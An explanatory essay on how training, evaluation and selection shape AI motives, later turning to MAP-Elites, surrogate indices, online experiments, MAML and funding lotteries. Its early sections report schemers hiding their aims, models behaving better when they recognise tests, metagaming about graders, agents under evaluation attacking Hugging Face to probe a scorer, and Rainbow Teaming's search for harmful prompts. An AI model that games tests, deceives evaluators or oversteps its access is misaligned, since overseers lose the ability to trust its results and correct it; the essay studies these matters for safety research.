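The definition of a motive is broad enough to fit any behaviour, because one can always describe an AI as having a separate motive for each thing it does. Redwood Research acknowledges this and considers it useful, since the same framework then covers both goals and habits. But it means that an AI's past behaviour can't refute the framework, and that the framework can be used to make predictions only when combined with assumptions about which motives are plausible.

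The order of events during training could also matter more than it does in the model. If training penalises crude cheating early on, the agent may stop exploring that kind of cheating and never discover a subtler version that would have earned more reward. Training might also change what the agent believes instead of what it wants. An agent trying to help could learn from a faulty test that its developers want answers written directly into the code. It would then cheat as a reward-seeker does, but would stop if the developers convinced it that they didn't want this.

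The follow-up also points out a more serious omission, the possibility that an AI might reflect on its motives and change them. Its author says this might be the main cause of AI motivations. Culture, as well as natural selection, has strongly shaped people's motives, and the author expects something similar once AI systems can remember more, communicate with each other and keep learning during deployment.

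If models keep learning after release, a test at release measures only the motives they start with. One copy of a model might adopt an ambitious goal, perhaps because someone gave it an ambitious task, and pass it to other copies through shared memory. If the chance of this is one in a million per task, the chance of it happening at least once in a million tasks is about 63%. Redwood Research's example of a trait spreading this way is a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself MechaHitler on the social network X.

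The behavioural selection model can cover such changes by predicting which motives will have influence at a particular time in deployment, instead of at release. That prediction would have to account for everything that selects among motives after release, including users, stored memories and any further training. Developers control much less of this than of a training run.

### Natural selection or selective breeding?

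If AI systems compete after release, natural selection might shape them too. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that it would make them selfish. Boudry and Friederich describe and reply to his argument in *The Selfish Machine*. Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring inherit the differences. AI systems meet all three, because there are many of them, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. Natural selection usually favours selfishness, so Hendrycks expects the most selfish and dominant systems to win.

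Boudry and Friederich point out that dog breeding also meets the three conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals because breeders refused to breed from aggressive ones. The conditions do not specify who selects or what they select for. AI development also differs from natural selection because developers borrow ideas from competing systems and redesign large parts at once, and GPT-4 did not create GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild.

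Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that control over breeding doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources.

A capable AI might work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that this objection assumes the selfishness it was supposed to explain. That is a good answer to the claim that natural selection will create selfish AI, but it doesn't address the schemer in the coding example. A schemer could have any aim, and could acquire it by accident in training. It would protect itself because it couldn't achieve its aim if developers removed it. Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave this argument, known as instrumental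 convergence, outside the scope of their paper.

Some writers on alignment compare training to selective breeding, since developers choose the training situations and the behaviour they reward. They find dogs somewhat reassuring because dogs have lower baseline stress hormones than wolves and respond strongly to human faces, and most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked.

### Was fitness ever an objective?

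Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training an AI to achieve something doesn't necessarily produce an AI that wants it. They point to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented contraception.

Critics reply that evolution never had one objective. Birds ate more of England's dark peppered moths until soot darkened the cities, then more of the light ones, and then more of the dark ones again once the air was cleaner. Biologists can calculate fitness in each period, but, as in the Price equation, it is only a measure of which individuals did better. On this view, evolution selected people for particular motives, such as caring for their children, and most people still have them. That would suggest motives instilled by training can last even when circumstances change.

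Defenders of the analogy answer that it works even if evolution had no single objective, as long as selection can leave a mind with general motives, such as curiosity or fear of death, that lead to very different actions in new conditions. For example, people eradicated smallpox without evolving any new drive to do so.

Both sides can accept that human motives persisted while their effect on birth rates changed. The human case is therefore a reason to expect an AI's motives to outlast training, but only weak evidence about whether they would then do harm. A single case also can't show how often harm would follow.

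### Who has foresight?

Neither natural selection nor gradient descent can favour a trait because it will be useful later. Breeders and AI developers can select for future usefulness by testing candidates in situations they expect to matter, but developers' foresight affects a model only through the data and scores they choose. Gradient descent can correct an unwanted behaviour far more efficiently than random mutation and selection can, provided the behaviour appears during training.

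AI systems may have foresight too, which matters more for alignment. A puppy can't work out what its breeder is looking for and adjust its behaviour to match, so how it behaves in the kennel is a fair sample of how it behaves with people. A language model is trained on text about AI training and may recognise when it is being tested. This understanding could make the intended motive easier to learn, since a model can represent what its developers want and a dog's genes can't. But it also allows a model with a different motive to behave well only when it expects someone to check.

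### Safety scores that follow capability

A safety benchmark should ideally measure something that capability benchmarks don't. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how often this is true. They combined the results of twelve capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models, using the direction in which the models differed most. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation across the benchmarks. They then measured the rank correlation between this score and the models' results on various safety benchmarks, scored so that higher always meant safer.

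| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral judgements | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions about people | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

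For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average. A laboratory that chose among these models by their ETHICS scores would mostly have chosen the most capable one. This is to be expected, because ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise what people consider right, and a reward-seeker or a schemer could learn to do that as well as a model with the intended motive. More capable models did worse on the two tests of how models tend to behave, MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test.

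How researchers calculate a score can matter as much as the property they want to measure. Ren and colleagues used two common formulas to measure calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy). Scores from one formula had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for the other.

A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that produced random numbers would have one too. With only 26 models, the figures are also imprecise, and a measured correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.64. The models ranged from half a billion weights to well over a hundred billion, so differences in capability were unusually likely to dominate the scores. Among models of similar ability, a benchmark that correlates with capability could still reveal differences in safety.

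### Models that recognise tests

Even a test that doesn't measure capability can mislead, because a model may act differently when it recognises the test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes joint work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The team read the reasoning that models wrote before answering. The share of this reasoning that showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late checkpoint of one experimental RL run. In a separate comparison using OpenAI's o3 model, some of the training intended to improve alignment at least doubled this awareness.

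These figures count only what the models wrote down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activations of six openly available models. In all six, a simple classifier using these activations could tell a test prompt from a deployment prompt more than 70% of the time when given one of each, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the activations contain information that separates the two kinds of prompt, but the classifier might be detecting differences in style, and the model might not use them.

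Hobbhahn reports that removing a model's awareness of being evaluated made covert harmful behaviour more common, and that adding awareness made it less common. If that holds generally, selecting on test results could favour models that recognise tests. Suppose one checkpoint misbehaves in 4% of cases, whether or not it is being tested. A second misbehaves in 1% of cases when it recognises a test and 10% when it does not. If the second recognises 80% of tests, it will misbehave in only 2.8% of them, and a laboratory selecting on test results will keep it. If it recognised only 20.6%, its measured rate would be 8.1%, and the laboratory would correctly keep the first.

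*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studies a broader habit called metagaming, which is reasoning about how a task will be graded or overseen when the task itself doesn't mention it. In o3 and newer OpenAI models, metagaming became more common during RL aimed at improving capabilities. The models did this in games and capability tests as well as in alignment tests, so RL wasn't only teaching them to spot safety tests. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a model increasingly favoured hints about what would earn reward over direct instructions as capabilities-focused RL continued.

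A model can reason about a grader without cheating, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't consider metagaming harmful in itself. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, an essay critical of their interpretation, reports that successful reward hacking remained very rare over the same part of training. A model might also think about the grader simply because the task is ambiguous and it needs to know what counts as a good answer.

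METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the main motive METR reconstructed was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. This doesn't prove that the agents valued reward for its own sake, because agents with a long-term aim, or with only a narrow habit of passing tests, could have had the same motive.

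More observations of the same kind wouldn't settle which motive was responsible. *From personas to intentions* recommends also examining models' internal workings and intervening so that the possible motives conflict. In the coding example, a developer could tell the agent that a particular test is faulty and that its result won't count. An agent with the intended motive should then write correct code, but so should a reward-seeker that believes the developer. The experiment would therefore need a second version in which the faulty test still counts.

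## Which methods select for usefulness that cannot yet be measured?

A laboratory can't score candidates on work nobody has started, but it can keep many different kinds of candidates in the hope that one will suit whatever comes next. It can also use past cases to learn which early measurements predict long-term outcomes, or train a model to learn new tasks quickly.

| Approach | What has to be true of the future | Main cost | Main tests so far |
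|---|---|---|---|
| Keep varied candidates | The differences that matter are among those the archive records | Evaluating a very large number of candidates | Damaged robots |
| Predict the distant outcome | Early measurements mean the same as they did in past cases | Following past cases to the end | Job training, development aid, changes to websites |
| Train for adaptability | New tasks resemble the training tasks | Repeating the adaptation many times during training | Small learning problems and puzzles |

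### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search selects candidates only for being different. MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set out in detail, also selects on score, but only among candidates that behave alike. The user chooses a score, such as a robot's speed, and a few features, such as its height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges gives a grid of cells. The program then takes these steps:

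1. It creates some random candidates, measures their scores and features, and puts the best candidate for each cell in that cell.
2. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes an altered copy of the candidate there.
3. It measures the copy's score and features to find the cell where it belongs.
4. It keeps the copy if that cell is empty or if the copy beats the occupant, which it then discards.
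5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

Suppose the fastest short, heavy robot runs at 9 km/h, and the program creates a tall, light one that runs at 3 km/h. The new robot survives if no other robot in the tall, light cell is faster, and it is then as likely to have offspring as the fast one. Its offspring may also belong in other cells. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which searching all the cells together produced better solutions in each cell than searching each one separately. They describe their own results as preliminary.

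In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues used this kind of archive to help a six-legged robot recover from damage. They described each gait by the share of time each leg spent on the ground, with five possible values per leg, which gives 15,625 cells. In simulation, they filled about 13,000 of these cells, each with the fastest gait they could find for it.

When the real robot slows down, it tries the gait with the highest predicted speed in the archive and measures its actual speed. It then revises its predictions for that gait and similar ones, and picks another. It stops when a gait's measured speed reaches 90% of the highest speed in the updated predictions. The robot does not diagnose the damage. The table compares the median speed it reached with that of a standard hand-designed gait.

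| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | Gait found by the robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Recovery took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials, and 90% of recoveries took between 24 and 134 seconds. The archive was essential. When Cully and colleagues instead had a standard search program adjust the gait's 36 settings directly, it found no gait that worked.

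Building the archive took millions of simulated gaits, but it had to be done only once for each robot design. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, also describe the large number of evaluations as the method's drawback. Simulating a gait takes little computation, but a laboratory could not afford to train thousands of large language models to fill a similar archive.

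Developers have used MAP-Elites on text given to language models. In 2024 Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues introduced Rainbow Teaming, which searches for prompts that make a chatbot give harmful answers. Its grid sorts prompts by type of harm and style of attack. One language model rewrites a prompt to fit another cell, and a second judges whether the new prompt produces a more harmful answer than the prompt already in that cell. The grid has no separate cell for an attack style that nobody listed.

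In most versions of the method, a person chooses the features, although Frans and colleagues mention newer variants that construct them automatically. The choice made little difference for the walking robot. Cully and colleagues got similar results with six features drawn at random from a list of 63. But people had written that list, and the robot's task was still to walk fast. If the task had been to carry a full glass, the archive might have been less useful, because the program had kept only the fastest gait in each cell, even when a slower one was steadier.

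An archive can also be less varied than it looks. Vassiliades and Mouret argue that the best candidates in different cells tend to have similar underlying designs, even when they behave very differently. If so, a change that harms one design could harm many.

### Predicting a distant outcome

Economists often want to know a policy's effect on outcomes that are years away. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that combines several early measurements into one prediction of the long-term outcome, using older data on people whose eventual outcomes are known.

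Suppose that, in the older data, each extra point on a mathematics test goes with a 0.4-point rise in the percentage of pupils who finish school, and each extra point in reading with a 0.6-point rise. A new experiment finds that smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 5 points and reading scores by 2. The predicted effect on finishing school is then 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2, or 3.2 percentage points.

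The prediction is right on average under three assumptions. First, the experiment must compare similar groups, which random assignment ensures. Second, the early measurements must capture everything through which the policy affects the outcome, which Athey and colleagues call surrogacy. If smaller classes also improve social skills that neither test measures, the prediction will miss that benefit. Third, the measurements must predict the outcome in the new experiment the same way they did in the older data, an assumption called comparability.

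Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme from the late 1980s. In Riverside, the programme raised participants' average employment rate over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. They set the long-term Riverside results aside and tried to predict them from early results there and full records from three other places. The table compares their predictions with those from a simpler method, which assumes that the average effect so far will last.

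| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme's effect faded with time, so the early average greatly overestimated the true effect. The surrogate index came close to the true effect after only 18 months.

The test supports comparability less well. People in Riverside had a long-term employment rate about 1 percentage point lower than people elsewhere with the same six-quarter record, a difference too large to be explained by chance. This caused little error here, but without assuming comparability, the data are consistent with any effect between −7.6 and 19.4 points.

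*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) tested the method on nine trials of development programmes, such as cash grants and deworming, that had run for 5 to 20 years. The method underestimated positive effects by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, probably in part because the early measurements missed some of what the programmes did. Its standard errors were about half those from the real long-term results.

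Underestimating every candidate equally would leave their ranking unchanged, but a candidate whose benefits come mostly through something nobody measured will be underestimated more than the others. Exaptations are likely to be such candidates. Bernard and colleagues also found no sign that the error was smaller when the index predicted outcomes well in the older data, so a laboratory can't use that accuracy to judge whether an index is safe to select on.

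### What online companies have learned

Online companies have far more practice than AI laboratories at selecting for outcomes they cannot yet measure, because the largest run over 10,000 experiments a year. In a typical experiment, some users get a changed version of a website for a week or two, but the company cares about how many people will still be using it in six months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports what 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop.

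The specialists thought that changes rarely help in the short run and harm in the long run, or the reverse. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The specialists also found it hard to beat the simplest predictor of a quantity's later value, which is its early value. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), which analyzes the Netflix experiments, argues that testing more ideas quickly is worth more than measuring each one's long-term effect reliably.

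The exceptions often involve quality. For a random group of users, Facebook turned off some of its penalties for clickbait and similar content. After a month, those users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube did the opposite and ranked "trashy" videos lower. After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5%, and a company deciding then would have dropped the change. By three months, watch time had risen above the comparison group's.

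These cases may be over-represented in published work because they are interesting. But Sigerson and colleagues describe systematic public evidence as scarce, because companies rarely run experiments long enough to detect a reversal.

The simplest predictor may hardly move during a short experiment. In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025) compared 70 measurements across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system. They judged each measurement by its sensitivity (the share of experiments in which it changed by more than chance would explain) and its correlation with the later number of daily users. Sensitive measurements tended to have low correlations. The early number of daily users had the highest correlation and the lowest sensitivity.

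One method uses a weighted average of several measurements and judges it on two standards, sensitivity and correlation. A set of weights is Pareto optimal if no other set does better on one standard without doing worse on the other. An average with a sensitivity of 20% and a correlation of 0.5 can be thrown out if another has 25% and 0.6, but not if the other has 25% and 0.4. A program finds all the Pareto optimal sets, and people choose among them.

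Zito and colleagues checked their chosen average on more than 500 later experiments. It was 8.5 times as sensitive as the early number of daily users. When the number of users in the last week of a 30-day experiment had changed, the average detected this 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the early number, and it never got the direction of the change wrong. Because the experiments lasted only 30 days, the test provides little evidence about effects that take a year to appear.

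### When a new environment breaks the link

All these predictions rely on a link learned from the past, and acting on a prediction can break that link. Athey and colleagues give the example of judging advertisements by clicks. Suppose 5% of people who clicked on past advertisements bought something. A new advertisement raises the click rate from 10% to 20%, so the predicted gain is 0.5 purchases per 100 people. If the new advertisement is clickbait and the extra visitors leave at once, the real gain is zero.

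Also measuring how long people spend on the site would reveal the problem, because those visitors leave quickly. But a designer who then selects advertisements on both measurements might favour one that leads to a confusing page, where people stay longer without buying. Sigerson and colleagues describe a similar case, in which people who are active on day 7 of an experiment are often still active on day 60. A company that sends everyone a notification every seven days will raise activity on day 7 without necessarily raising it on day 60.

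Hidden causes can make a prediction wrong even if nobody exploits it. People with a lot of free time use a website more both now and later, which makes extra use now look more valuable than it is. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains how this can lead a company to adopt a change that raises use in the short term but lowers it in the long term. That paper and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develop corrections for hidden causes. Correcting the old data can't help, though, if the relationship between short-term and long-term outcomes is different in the new environment.

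Companies deal with such changes partly by limiting each prediction to one kind of experiment. The specialists at the workshop warned that an index learned from changes to notifications could be very misleading for changes to ranking. Zito and colleagues refit their average every five or six months. An AI laboratory could do the same with pass@64 or any other predictor of performance after further training, as long as it kept taking some models through the later stages of training. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

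### Training for adaptability

Meta-learning selects for the ability to learn. Its best-known method is MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017. It looks for starting weights from which a few steps of gradient descent are enough to learn a new task, using one loop inside another:

- The inner loop takes the current starting weights and trains them briefly on a few examples of one task.
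- The outer loop measures how well the trained weights do on new examples of that task, repeats this for other tasks, and changes the starting weights so that the results after training improve.

The best starting weights for learning can be very different from the weights that score best now. Suppose a model has a single weight w, with a loss of 0.9(w − 1)² on task A and 0.1(w + 1)² on task B. The inner loop takes one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5, which removes 90% of the distance to the best weight for task A but only 10% for task B.

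| Starting weight | Average loss before the step | Average loss after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.131 |
| −0.8 | 1.46 | 0.016 |

A starting weight of 0.8 gives the lowest average loss before further training, but −0.8 gives the lowest loss after one step. The model can learn task A quickly from almost any starting weight, so it should start close to the answer for task B. Selecting on current loss would favor 0.8, even though its loss is eight times that of −0.8 after one step, because its loss before that step is only one-eighth as high.

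This advantage depends on the training tasks. If the next task has a loss of 0.1(w − 3)², one step from −0.8, the start that MAML selected, leaves a loss of 1.17, three times the 0.39 left by one step from 0.8.

Frans and colleagues used the same two-loop structure to train the network that does the selecting, with a complete run of evolution as the inner loop. They trained a separate network for each type of puzzle, so their results don't show whether a network trained on one type would help with another.

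MAML also takes a lot of computation for large models, because the outer loop has to calculate how the result of each inner loop depends on the starting weights. Developers now mostly pretrain one large model on broad data, then adapt it by fine-tuning or by putting examples in the prompt. Ordinary pretraining doesn't select for performance after fine-tuning, but a laboratory that fine-tunes several small models and uses the results to choose its weight decay is running a crude outer loop by hand.

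### Drawing lots for research money

Research funders face the same problem as laboratories, and some have responded with partial lotteries. Reviewers first reject weak proposals and may fund the best ones directly. A random draw then decides among the rest.

The Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded its Explorer Grants by lottery since 2013, after a panel checks that each proposal is workable and could transform its field. In a survey of applicants, 63% of those who replied found the lottery acceptable. The British Academy began trying a lottery for its small grants in 2022 and has reported a more diverse group of award holders, though other changes could have contributed. Neither result shows whether lotteries lead to more discoveries, which may take decades to appear.

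Simulations can model decades of research funding in minutes. In 2019 the philosopher Shahar Avin published a model in which a funder supports scientists as they explore a landscape of possible projects, some more valuable than others. Funding that included a random draw did much better than peer review on large landscapes. This result depended on the landscape's size, and it is unclear how closely real research resembles a large landscape.

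A lottery also lets a laboratory find out how well its score predicts later value, an advantage that doesn't depend on the model. According to Sigerson and colleagues, companies usually stop experiments early when the effects are very large, good or bad, so they have little long-term data on such changes. A laboratory that continues only its top scorers will likewise never learn how the others would have turned out. If it gives a few places by lot, it can compare the results with those of its top scorers.

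### Dividing ten places

Suppose a laboratory can continue work on ten candidates and needs at least one to succeed. Each top scorer has a 20% chance of success if conditions stay the same and a 1% chance if they change. The laboratory could instead choose candidates from different cells of an archive, each with a 5% chance either way. The numbers are invented, and the table assumes that candidates succeed or fail independently.

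| Top scorers | Varied candidates | Chance of a success, stable conditions | Chance of a success, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 89% | 10% |
| 8 | 2 | 85% | 17% |
| 5 | 5 | 75% | 26% |
| 0 | 10 | 40% | 40% |

Giving two places to varied candidates loses 4 percentage points if conditions stay the same and gains 7 if they change. With these numbers, the laboratory should give all ten places to top scorers unless it thinks the chance of a change is above about 35%. Above about 60%, ten varied candidates would be better than ten top scorers.

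The answer is very different if the top scorers resemble each other. Suppose they are neighbouring checkpoints from one training run, and either all succeed or all fail. Ten of them then have the same 20% chance of a success as one. Keeping one and filling the other nine places with varied candidates raises that chance to 50% in stable conditions, and from 1% to 38% in changed ones. The laboratory would therefore gain from variety even if it were certain that conditions would stay the same.
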